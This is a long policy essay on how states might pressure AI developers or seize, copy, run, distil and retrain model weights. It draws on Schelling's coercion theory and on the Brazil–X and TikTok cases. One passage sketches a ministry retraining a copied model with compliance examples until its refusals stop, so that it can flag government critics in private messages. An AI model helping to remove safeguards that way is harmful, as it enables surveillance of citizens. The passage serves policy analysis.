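# Model weights as portable assets in disputes between states and AI developers

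## What model weights are and how states press technology companies

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that determine how it responds to input. They are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model. Governments want various things from AI developers, such as user data, limits on what a model will answer, and a say over who may buy. They have pressed search engines and social networks for similar things since the early years of the web. Unlike those companies, an AI developer has a main product that can be copied as a file, so a government may be able to get it even if the company refuses.

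### Weights, training and running a model

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small calculating units. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, which is the strength of that connection, adds up the products and passes on a new number.

Very small models make this easier to picture. *MiniGPT* (2026) describes a teaching model that processes the text of Shakespeare one character at a time. The model stores 384 numbers for each of the 65 characters in its vocabulary, so that table alone contains 24,960 weights. In February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published an even smaller model in a single file of about 200 lines of code. Julio points out in *Demystifying AI* that it has 4,192 weights, compared with hundreds of billions in a commercial chatbot.

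Nobody chooses these numbers by hand. They start out random, and a training program adjusts them. The program feeds the model a passage of text, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next character. The program then compares those probabilities with the character that actually comes next and computes a penalty, the loss:

L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(next character | the characters before it)

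Here T is the number of positions in the passage, and the sum runs over all of them. A model that gives all 65 characters the same probability has a loss of ln 65, or about 4.17. If training raises the probability of the right character to one half, the loss falls to 0.69. After each batch of text the program works out, for every weight w, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way:

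w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. Large text models train on the same objective, with fragments of words in place of single characters.

The scale of training makes the weights valuable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, the developer refines the model on narrower data, rewarding the answers it wants and penalising those it does not. This stage produces much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and most of what that money buys is stored in the weights.

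The weights stay fixed once training ends. To run the model, software loads them onto chips and turns the user's text into numbers. It passes those numbers through the layers, picks a likely next fragment of text, adds it to the existing text and repeats the process. Running the model requires the weights, a program that applies them, and hardware, but not the training data or the developer's staff. Developers usually add other parts that are not in the weights, such as web search, a chat window, and filters that block harmful requests and answers.

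### Hosted access and open-weight release

Hosted access is use of a model over the internet while the weights stay on machines that the developer controls or rents. It covers both the chat window and the programming interface through which other companies build the model into their products. Users send text and get text back without getting access to the weights. The developer can watch for misuse, change the model quickly, and close any or all accounts. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude chatbot, shut off all access to two new models in June 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

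An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", but many developers withhold the training code and data, and some attach licence conditions. A developer that publishes weights gives up the control it would keep by hosting the model itself. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted in 2024 that developers who have released weights cannot withdraw access to them or moderate how people use them. It gave the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. A website that hosts a model can remove it, but people who have downloaded the file can keep sharing it.

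A developer can also choose an option between the two, such as sharing its weights only with vetted researchers. In disputes with states, the important question is who has a copy, meaning a working duplicate of the weights held by anyone other than the developer, with or without the developer's consent.

### Home, host and rival states

How hard a government can press a developer depends first on what it can reach. The home state is the one whose law governs the developer and its staff. A host state is one where the developer sells its services but is not based. A rival state is interested in the developer's models but has little or no legal power over the developer. These labels describe a state's relation to a particular developer, so the United States is the home state for Anthropic and a host state for a French developer with American customers.

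| | Staff and offices | Servers | Contracts | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home state | Headquarters, executives, most engineers | Those on its soil, and others through orders to the company | Its own purchases, and rules on sales to anyone | Can restrict who may use the model, at home and abroad |
| Host state | The local branch, if there is one | Those on its soil | Its own purchases, and the terms for selling locally | Can block or limit the service for its residents |
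| Rival state | People who travel there or have ties there | None by legal order; possibly some by intrusion | Few or none | Can block the service for its residents |

A developer's home state has the most power over it. In 2026, the Trump administration restricted access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without taking possession of any weights. In June, it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could not reliably comply with such a restriction and withdrew both models for everyone. Two weeks later, the administration let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). That same day, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that only customers approved by the administration would get its new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI went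 along with the arrangement but said it did not want it to become the long-term default.

A host state can reach only what the company has placed within its borders, and several have passed laws to make companies place more there. The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued in 2006 that governments keep their hold on the internet by coercing and controlling local intermediaries, according to the summary in *Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, Who Controls the Internet?* (Movius, 2007). *What does Russia's new “hostage-taking” law mean for social media companies?* (Global Voices, 2022) explains a Russian law that, since January 2022, has required foreign sites with more than 500,000 daily Russian users to set up a local branch or legal entity. Germany had a similar rule earlier, aimed at hate speech. WILMAP (2021), a Stanford project that tracks internet liability laws, carried warnings that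 such rules expose individual employees to intimidation in other countries.

Article 54 of the European Union's AI Act requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before putting a general-purpose model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers to the EU's AI Office. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risks. Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is strong when the developer hosts the model, because it can cut off European users. If the weights are open, a recall can end the developer's own distribution but cannot bring back copies that others have already downloaded.

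For an American developer, the obvious rival state is China. It has no developer's headquarters to raid and no American executives to summon, but it can still put pressure on individuals. In March 2026, Chinese officials called two co-founders of Manus, an AI start-up that Meta had bought for $2 billion, to a meeting in Beijing, questioned them about foreign-investment rules and told them that they could not leave the country. Both men were based in Singapore, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The following month, China prohibited the investment and required the parties to withdraw, according to Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026). China plainly claimed legal authority over Manus, so this was not purely a case of a rival state pressing a foreign company. It does suggest that an office abroad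 gives limited protection to founders whom a government can still reach.

### Taking and making someone give

Governments mostly ask AI developers to take some action. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and civil-society groups, sorts state interventions into hard rules, soft rules, investment, procurement and informal influence in its *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* (2025). All of these influence a company's choices. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) covers two common demands on hosted models, for user data and for limits on content. In one American case, investigators knew what a suspect had typed into ChatGPT and wanted the name behind the account. Only the company could match the two, and it could do so only because it had kept the records.

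The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard account of how such pressure works in *Arms and Influence* (1966). The first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, begins with the difference between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you". Schelling called the first brute force and the second coercion. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020) observes that military officers associate the word "coercion" with blackmail, but Schelling used it for any case in which one party gets another to act by threatening harm. His examples included the punishment of criminals, so a lawful fine can be coercive in this sense.

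Brute force has to overcome the other side's strength, regardless of what the other side wants, while coercion depends entirely on what the other side wants and fears. Force achieves something only when someone uses it, but a threat works best when nobody has to carry it out. A threat must also come with a promise to spare the victim if they comply, because a victim who expects to suffer either way has no reason to give in. And complying must be less bad for the victim than the punishment would be.

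Schelling writes that force "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration". In his example, a police officer can knock a man down but needs him to walk to jail, so the officer uses a hold that hurts until the man moves.

Schelling adds that the same act can be coercion at one level and force at another, which complicates how the local-representative laws work. German bombs in 1940 were meant to terrify Londoners, but for Churchill's government they mainly slowed transport and work. Likewise, a threat to jail a company's local manager coerces the manager, but people at headquarters may see it as the loss of an office, unless they care enough about the manager to give in.

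### A small example

Suppose the interior ministry of a host state wants a hosted model to read citizens' private messages and flag critics of the government. The developer's terms of use forbid this. The ministry first demands that the developer allow it, threatening a large fine. The developer can comply, refuse, or leave the country. If it refuses, the ministry can punish it, drop the matter, or try to take the model.

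Let c be what compliance would cost the developer in lost customers, resignations and conscience. Let F be the fine, p the chance that the ministry imposes it after a refusal, and q the chance that it imposes it anyway, after the developer has complied. Let m be the value of the local market, which the developer loses by leaving. Then the expected costs are:

- comply: c + qF
- refuse: pF
- leave: m

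Complying costs a developer less than refusing only if c < (p − q)F, where c is the cost of doing what the state asks, F is the fine, and p and q are the chances of being fined after refusing and after complying. A low q corresponds to Schelling's promise that those who comply will not be punished. Suppose c is $40 million, F is $100 million, p is 0.6 and q is 0.1, and leaving the country would mean losing a market worth $80 million. Complying then costs $50 million and refusing $60 million, so the developer complies. If the ministry has a record of fining companies that obeyed, and q is 0.3, complying costs $70 million and the developer refuses. If the market is worth only $45 million, the developer leaves in both cases. These calculations assume that the state cannot collect the fine once the developer has left, which is roughly true of a host state but not of a home state, where leaving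 means moving the company and its people and may be impossible. If a developer would not do the work for any amount of money, c is infinite and no fine is large enough to make it comply.

These quantities don't settle whether taking the weights will work, because the ministry must first get access to them. It may find them on a server in its own territory, or it may need a spy or an intruder, and the developer's security matters more than its principles. Running a model from its weights needs no help from the developer, so a ministry with a copy and the hardware could sort messages as it pleased. Schelling's limit applies to making next year's model, for which the ministry would need somebody's collaboration.

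A ministry that seized a social network's servers would gain much less than one that seized a model's weights. Social networks depend on network effects, which means the service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A messaging app is worth little to someone whose friends all use a different one, however good the software. The users create that value, and seizing the servers would not bring them along. A model, by contrast, works as well for a single user as it does for each of a million.

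Copying also differs from the kind of taking Schelling mainly had in mind. An army that takes a province deprives its enemy of it, whereas a developer whose weights are copied by a state can still sell and improve the model, but can no longer fully control how people use it. Schelling's two routes, threat and seizure, were meant for things that only one side can hold at a time. They leave open what changes when one side can copy the thing in dispute, so that both can hold it.

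## What a state can and cannot take from a social platform

Seizing a social platform's servers does not give a state the platform's users. Suppose a platform has 300 million users, 20 million of them in the state that wants it. If police took the program and the records of who follows whom from the local data centre, engineers could probably get a copy of the site running, but it would be missing the 280 million users outside the state.

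A resident who logged in to the state's copy would find at most the other 20 million residents, because everyone abroad would still be using the original. Since n users can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the copy has about 200 trillion possible connections, less than half of one per cent of the original's roughly 45,000 trillion. This comparison overstates the damage, because most people mainly follow others who share their language. But the copy might not attract all 20 million, since residents may not trust a network that their government runs, and each one who stays away gives the others less reason to join.

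A state can also get a national platform by slower means. *TikTok and China's Digital Platforms* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, describes how China restricted foreign internet companies from the late 1990s and promoted Chinese competitors, such as Sina Weibo against Twitter. Companies can also buy users. In 2017 the Chinese company ByteDance bought musical.ly, a short-video app with 80 million monthly US users, and used that audience to launch TikTok. The users stayed because the seller handed over a running service. A state that wants the same result needs the owner's cooperation, so it has to rely on Schelling's second route, which is to make someone give what it wants.

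A state can threaten to fine a social platform, order internet providers to block it, or arrest staff within its reach. If blocked, the platform loses its audience in that country and the advertising that goes with it, and becomes less useful to people elsewhere who follow someone there. But a block also cuts residents off from their contacts and customers, and the company can hope that they will blame the government. Network effects therefore give both sides more bargaining power, because the more people use the platform, the more the company and the state each lose from a block.

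### Brazil and X, 2024

On 7 April 2024, Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered the social network X, formerly Twitter, to obey Brazilian court orders and, in particular, not to reactivate profiles that the courts had told it to block. Poynter (2024) put the penalty at R$100,000 (about $20,000) a day for each profile. X's owner, Elon Musk, refused to remove dozens of right-wing accounts accused of spreading disinformation or to name a new legal representative in Brazil, according to Jamaica Observer's *X says paid Brazil fines to have ban lifted* (2024).

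By the end of August X owed R$18.3 million (about $3.4 million) in fines, according to Currence (2024), but Musk had not changed his mind. On 30 August Moraes suspended X throughout Brazil until it obeyed the court's orders, paid its fines and named a representative. Zanin (2024), a justice on the panel that upheld the suspension on 2 September, quotes those conditions.

Brazilian internet providers carried out the block, much as Goldsmith and Wu's work on local intermediaries would have predicted. Congresso em Foco's *1ª Turma do STF decide nesta segunda se mantém ou derruba suspensão* reported that Moraes also set a fine of R$50,000, roughly $9,000, for anyone who got around the block with a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be in another country. A company that leaves a country can often avoid paying its fines there, but Musk had another business in Brazil. Moraes temporarily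 froze the accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, to cover what X owed, according to Interaksyon's *Musk's X gets OK to resume service in Brazil*.

Some users sided with the platform. A photograph in *Brazil lifts ban on Elon Musk's X after platform complies* (Sahmkow, 2024) shows supporters of the former president Jair Bolsonaro at an Independence Day rally in São Paulo, holding a sign that thanks Musk. The court kept the block in place for another month. Its judges did not need votes, and Bolsonaro's supporters were not the people whose anger would worry them most.

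In mid-September X briefly came back through a technical workaround that it called "inadvertent". It went offline again after Moraes threatened more fines. Later that month X named a representative and started blocking the accounts. Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024) reports that early in October X paid its fines into the wrong bank account, which delayed its return by a few days. The fines totaled R$28.6 million, or $5.1 million, according to Brazil Reports' *X unblocked in Brazil following payment of fines* (2024). Moraes let X return on 8 October, 39 days after ordering the block.

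Money largely explains why X gave in. It had more than 22 million users in Brazil, so the fines came to about 23 US cents per user, while staying away meant losing one of its biggest markets. X also had good reason to expect that complying would end the block, which is the kind of promise Schelling thought a threat needs. In 2022 the same court had suspended the messaging app Telegram for lacking a representative, and Telegram returned after naming one.

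Brazil never tried to take over X, so the case is not direct evidence about seizure. But the court wanted X to block particular accounts and to have someone in the country who could answer for it, and possessing X's code would have achieved neither.

### The forced sale of TikTok's US business, 2020 to 2026

The United States wanted more from TikTok than Brazil wanted from X. American officials feared that China's government could access US users' data or use the app's recommendations to influence them, so they wanted the app to have a different owner. In 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business. He also issued a separate order restricting the app, but the courts blocked that order.

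The most valuable software in the dispute was TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which chooses each user's next video based on what that person has watched. It relies on trained models, so a company can copy it and train it further, much as it can with a chatbot's weights. In August 2020 China placed such algorithms under export control. *Identity politics the TikTok deal Chinese export controls* (Internet Governance Project, 2025) translates the listed item as "personalized information recommendation service technology based on data analytics". China proposed similar controls on some AI models in 2026.

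ByteDance now needed Beijing's approval to sell the algorithm outright. Beijing also had influence inside the company. According to the Congressional Research Service, a firm backed by China's internet regulator owns 1% of the ByteDance company that owns TikTok's core technology, and the state has a seat on that company's board.

Either government could block a deal over TikTok, but neither could get everything it wanted alone. The United States could cut Americans off from the app, but it had no legal power over ByteDance's engineers in China. China could withhold the algorithm but could not move American users to another service.

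In 2023 ByteDance, TikTok's owner, offered to store US data in the United States, set up an independent board and let American officials examine its code. Congress wanted a sale instead, and a 2024 law gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to find a non-Chinese owner for TikTok, or else app stores and hosting companies would have to drop the app. The Supreme Court upheld the law. ByteDance found no buyer and took TikTok offline for several hours at the deadline. On the first day of his second term, Trump signed an order to keep the app running while his administration looked for a deal.

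With that blackout, the platform carried out its own threat, and the government gave way almost at once. It is hard to say how much of this was due to users. Trump clearly cared about their opinion. When the deal closed a year later, he wrote that he hoped "those who use and love TikTok" would remember him (Huamani, 2026, *Trump thanks Xi, hails himself for closing TikTok deal*). But TikTok was also a bargaining chip in trade talks that covered tariffs, semiconductors and rare earths, and Trump may have wanted to preserve that leverage.

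American and Chinese officials agreed on a framework in Madrid in September 2025. Wang Jingtao, deputy head of China's internet regulator, said the framework covered licensing of the algorithm and that Beijing would review the technology export. The companies completed the deal on 22 January 2026.

A new joint venture runs TikTok's US service using a licensed copy of the algorithm, and ByteDance still owns the underlying intellectual property. Silver Lake's announcement, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, says the venture will retrain, test and update the algorithm on US user data and keep it in the US cloud of the software company Oracle. The venture also decides what content to remove. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15% of the venture, and ByteDance holds 19.9%. TikTok's global business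 keeps US advertising, marketing and online shopping, and the connection between the US app and the rest of TikTok.

The low price suggests that ByteDance kept much of the business's value. Vice President JD Vance valued the deal at about $14 billion, while many analysts had valued the business at $35 billion to $50 billion. According to Fortune's *Trump's TikTok deal won't cut off China's algorithm* (2025), the price made sense for ByteDance only if it also received a licence fee. Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, cites a Bloomberg report that the fee might reach half of the venture's US profits.

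It is disputed whether the deal satisfies the 2024 law. The law forbids the American business to work with ByteDance on running a recommendation algorithm, as Huamani noted when the deal closed. In the deal's favour, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that the venture works independently of ByteDance and is revising the algorithm itself. But that opinion was about a different law, on government phones and computers, and it relied for its facts on a letter from the venture's own general counsel.

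Tech Policy Press' *US power play over TikTok did nothing to protect Americans* argues that Oracle can audit the algorithm but cannot change it alone or refuse updates that come from ByteDance's technology. Investors in TikTok's competitors, who are suing over the deal, allege in the *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) that ByteDance and the American venture still have a deep operational relationship. Outsiders have little to check these claims against, and in May 2026 Senator Ed Markey complained that the venture had disclosed little about its safeguards (*Letter to TikTok USDS*, 2026).

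ByteDance could supply a copy of the algorithm and keep using the original everywhere else. The American users stayed on the same app while its owners changed. A stolen copy of the algorithm would have given an American buyer a good way to choose videos, but no audience and no supply of new videos. ByteDance also kept some leverage through the connection to global TikTok, because American users still want videos and followers from abroad. Before the deal closed, the Internet Governance Project asked whether the venture could maintain the service without further technical help from ByteDance. If it cannot, it will still depend partly on the company Congress wanted to remove, even with a licensed copy of the algorithm.

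### Do chatbots have the same hold on their users?

Even without network effects, people can find it hard to leave a chatbot, and some of the reasons are getting stronger. The chatbot may store notes about its user's work and preferences, and may have permission to use their email, calendar and files. In a company, staff learn what a particular model does well, and engineers build software around it. If chatbots become as hard to leave as social networks, an AI developer could respond to a threatened block much as ByteDance did, by letting users see what they would lose.

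This objection is partly right. A state that blocks a popular chatbot will annoy many people and disrupt some businesses. Replacing a model throughout a large organisation can be slow and costly, as the Pentagon's dispute over Claude illustrates. A developer with millions of dependent users has more bargaining power than one whose customers can switch quickly.

But this kind of lock-in is a switching cost rather than a network effect. Someone who leaves a social network on their own loses their contacts for as long as those contacts stay behind, whereas someone who leaves a chatbot has to set up another one. The setup might take ten hours, but it happens only once and doesn't depend on what other users do. After that, the user loses only the difference in quality between the two models, which may be large or small.

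The effect of lock-in also depends on where it is stored. Notes about a user are usually in the developer's databases, and permissions to read email belong to accounts on the developer's service. Neither is in the weights, so a state that copied only the weights would have to ask users to start again. Workplace habits, however, still work with a copy. If a company has spent a year learning how to phrase requests for one model, a copy of that model will respond to them in much the same way. This kind of lock-in helps whoever holds a copy, because customers can move to the state's version without relearning much.

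Chatbots could still develop network effects. Colleagues might share projects that work only inside one service, or AI agents acting for different people might deal most easily with agents from the same company. The developer would then have some of a social platform's protection against seizure, because a state that copied the weights would not get those connections. But the copy would still work for someone who wants a model to write code or sort documents, even if it had no other users.

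The table compares a typical social platform with an AI developer whose main product is a hosted model. The entry on seizure assumes that the state can get the weights, which is often the hardest part.

| | Social platform | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| What seizure yields | Software and stored data, but no users abroad and perhaps few at home | A working model, but not users' accounts on the developer's service or future versions |
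| What a block costs the state | Residents lose contacts, audiences and customers whom they cannot easily reach elsewhere | Residents lose a tool and the time they spent setting it up, but can switch one at a time |
| What the firm can withdraw | The whole service, including links to people abroad | Hosted access, support and newer versions, but not a copy that the state already runs |
| Whether the loss can be reversed | Usually, if the block is short: X returned after 39 days and TikTok after a few hours | Access can resume after a block, but the developer cannot reliably recall copied weights |

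## What a copy of the weights gives its holder

Copying a large model takes minutes over a fast connection. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in December 2024, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second link carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so it can transfer them in about nine minutes. A 100-megabit-per-second home connection would take about 15 hours.

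Open-weight models have grown since then. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a successor with 1.6 trillion weights, and in July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. Kimi K3 stores most of its weights in half a byte each, and at that size all of them would take up 1,400 gigabytes. The download is larger, at 1,561 gigabytes as measured by the cloud company Hyperstack, because the format adds scaling factors and some parts of the model keep higher precision. It takes about 21 minutes over the same 10-gigabit link.

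### What the holder saves, and what running the model costs

DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-weight model on 2,048 Nvidia chips (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, 2025). The cost is usually given as $5.576 million, which DeepSeek calculated by pricing 2.788 million chip-hours at $2 each. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that this figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. Training took about 57 days' worth of time on the 2,048 chips, some 9,000 times as long as it takes to copy the resulting weights.

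The full cost of developing such a model, which someone who copies the file avoids, is much higher, though nobody outside DeepSeek knows by how much. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, cites analysts who put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million. That figure overstates the cost of one model, because the hardware also served other purposes. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6% of research computing budgets at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was in that range, its research and final run together cost $25 million to $58 million in computing time, before salaries.

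The holder still has to pay for hardware to run the model. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek report that a server costing about $10,000 can run DeepSeek-V3 for one person. It produces nearly 20 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), which is faster than most people read. A server this cheap is enough because the model uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token.

Kimi K3 needs much more hardware. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a free program for running models, gives the minimum as eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or sixteen B200s. Hyperstack ran it on 32 older H100s, which together rent for $64 an hour. That is a bad bargain for one person, since Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output, or about $5.40 an hour for a constant 100 tokens a second. A state that only wants to use the model is better off buying hosted access. A copy is worth the extra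 cost if the state expects the developer to refuse it service, or wants to do things the developer would forbid.

A state would need a data centre to serve a million users. If 2% of them were waiting for an answer at the busiest moment and each received 50 tokens a second, the chips would have to produce a million tokens a second. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, measured nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt for the larger DeepSeek-V4 model at that speed per user. They used B200 chips, which each take about 2.17 kilowatts including cooling and other overheads. The state would therefore need about 2 megawatts and 920 chips, and perhaps several times more if people often sent in long documents, since the chips have to process those as well.

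Offering a model to the public can take not many fewer chips than the 2,048 that trained DeepSeek-V3. A state that steals a model escapes the cost of training it but still needs a lot of hardware to serve it publicly. American export controls on advanced chips can therefore slow such a state even after it has the weights. They do much less to stop a ministry that wants the model for a few hundred officials.

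### What the file leaves out

A weights file does nothing until a program loads it, and someone has to write parts of that program for a new model. Moonshot showed vLLM's developers the design of Kimi K3 before release and contributed code, but the developers still had to redesign how their software stores the earlier parts of a conversation. Inferact, a company founded by the vLLM team, also trained a small companion model that guesses several tokens ahead for Kimi K3 to check in one pass. The companion model raised single-user speed on 16 chips from 118 to 370 tokens a second.

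DeepSeek-V4's release shows what can go wrong. On the first day, Shan and colleagues got only one or two tokens a second per user from AMD's chips. AMD's engineers improved throughput more than a hundredfold in 26 days. Nvidia's program had a worse fault. It was written for layers 4,096 numbers wide, but the larger DeepSeek-V4 model has layers 7,168 wide. When an error message appeared, Nvidia's engineers removed it without fixing the mismatch, and for more than a week the program ran normally but produced invalid text.

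A state with a stolen model would have to find such faults without help from the developer or a public community of users. This would probably delay it by only weeks or months, because skilled engineers can work out much of a model's design from the names and sizes of the tables in the file. They can also get help from AI. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that an early version of the model did most of the team's work optimising the low-level code that runs on the chips.

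The weights file also lacks the tools that let a model search the web, edit files or run commands. Moonshot AI warns that Kimi K3's answers may become highly unstable if the surrounding software doesn't return its earlier reasoning to it, and recommends its own program, Kimi Code. But these tools seem fairly easy to replace once the holder knows the right format. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives scores on a software-engineering test of 67.5 with Kimi Code and 67.3 with a simple outside tool. On Moonshot's own coding test, the model did slightly better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with Kimi Code.

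Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out that Moonshot published its method for collecting training data but not the datasets. Without the data, a holder of the weights cannot repeat the training or trace a strange answer to the text behind it. The holder also lacks the developer's staff, who would repair faults, answer customers' questions and build the next version.

### Weights and the know-how behind them

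Brass-Gershovich and colleagues separate the weights from what they call algorithmic insights, meaning new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight might be a new architecture, a way of cleaning data, a method of training on human ratings, or a trick for running the finished model faster. The definition also excludes raw data and knowledge that is already public.

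*DeepSeek-V4* describes a training fix that a copy of the weights would not reveal. The model sends each token to a few of its several hundred sub-networks, called experts. During training the loss sometimes jumped, and going back to an earlier saved state did not stop the jumps from recurring. DeepSeek's engineers found that choosing the experts with a slightly older version of the weights helped, as did capping extreme values. They say they do not fully understand why either fix works. Someone with only the finished weights would see no sign of the first fix and might lose weeks to the same problem in their own training run. DeepSeek published the fix, but a company that wanted to keep its lead could have kept it secret.

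Know-how is harder to guard than weights. A company can keep weights on a limited number of servers and ban them from laptops, but know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to give away in casual conversation. The 20 experts the RAND team consulted rated it highly feasible for any attacker to spy through human contacts or exploit weaknesses in a company's staffing and procedures.

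A stolen weights file is useful at once, whereas a stolen training method is useful only to someone with chips, data and engineers, who can then apply it to every later model. The RAND report cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which works out to a factor of about 2.8 per year. The file would be enough for the interior ministry in the earlier example, which wanted to sort private messages. A state that wants to build its own leading models also needs the know-how, and may need the cooperation of the people who have it.

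A copy of the weights gives its holder some of the developer's know-how, since the weights reveal parts of the model's design. The holder can also use the copy for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. People can also do this with hosted access, and Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But a developer can notice such traffic and close the accounts, and its customers usually see only the text of each answer. Someone who holds the weights can also see the probability the model gave to every possible next token.

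DeepSeek used this fuller information to merge several specialist models of its own into DeepSeek-V4. At each position in the text, the new model, or student, learned to reduce

D = Σ p_student(v) · ln [p_student(v) / p_teacher(v)]

where the sum runs over every token v in a vocabulary of about 128,000. D is zero only when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher. A state with a stolen copy could use it as the teacher in the same way, with nobody to cut off the supply of answers. Its own model would pick up many of the original's abilities, though its engineers would still not know how the developer had produced them.

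### Changing a copy

A holder with chips and skilled staff can retrain a copy to behave differently. The method is the same as in ordinary training, except that it starts from the copied weights instead of random ones. An interior ministry, for example, could have officials label 20,000 messages as either critical of the government or harmless, then train the model to give the same labels. If the model refused such work, the ministry could add examples in which it complied, until the refusals stopped. The ministry would not have to remove any filters that the developer runs separately, because they would not be in the copy.

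Adjusting every weight takes much more memory than running the model. A standard setup needs about 16 bytes per weight. Four hold the weight and its gradient, and the other twelve hold a higher-precision copy of the weight and two running averages that steady the updates. For Kimi K3 this comes to about 45 terabytes, the combined memory of 560 H100 chips, whereas Hyperstack needed only 32 to run it.

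A cheaper method leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If W is one table of weights, the altered model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow table and A a short, wide one. A table of 7,168 by 7,168 has about 51 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they have only 229,376, less than half of one per cent as many. The chips still have to hold the whole model, but only the small tables need gradients and running averages.

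Companies already retrain other developers' models. The published weights of Kimi K3 can be modified and used locally (Lv 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). A month after their release, *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini 2026) described how the company Applied Compute trained the model further as a coding agent. The company had to rebuild parts of its training system to handle the model's size.

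Retraining can more easily change what a model will do than make it much more capable. The ministry's 20,000 messages might contain a million tokens, whereas DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion. This limit hardly matters for surveillance, because the original model can already read and classify text.

### Four ways to hold the weights

How much a state can do with a model depends on where the weights are and who runs the machines. The table compares four common arrangements, assuming none uses the hardware locks described later.

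| Where the weights are | Who can switch the model off | Who can change it | Who could seize it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers in its home state, with hosted access only | The developer, or the home state by ordering it to; other states can only block their own residents | The developer | The home state, if its law allows; others only by theft |
| A data centre on another state's soil | The developer, remotely; the state where it stands, by cutting power or connections | The developer, unless someone takes a copy | The state where it stands, by entering the building |
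| A closed government network | The government that runs it; the developer only with that government's cooperation | The government, if its staff can get at the files; otherwise the developer, through updates | That government already has the machine |
| Published for download | Each holder, for its own copy only | Anyone with enough computing power | Nobody needs to |

OpenAI's work with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, is an example of deployment on a closed network. *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an agreement to work with Microsoft to put one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. When the agreement was announced in early 2025, Los Alamos said it would move Venado to a secure, classified network.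 By August, OpenAI's o3 model was running on the machine (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

OpenAI cannot shut o3 down over the internet because the model runs on a closed network. It can decline to deliver newer models and rely on its contract, but the laboratory's operators control the machine. Whether they could also copy or retrain o3 depends on how OpenAI and Microsoft packaged it. The government involved is also that of OpenAI's home state, so it has other legal means of pressing the company. Anthropic's Claude was already running on classified networks by then, and the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic was partly about who controlled Claude's use there.

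In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts planned for 2026. G42, an Emirati company whose chairman was also the UAE's national security adviser, was to build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it. If OpenAI serves its models from the site, it has to keep a usable copy of their weights there.

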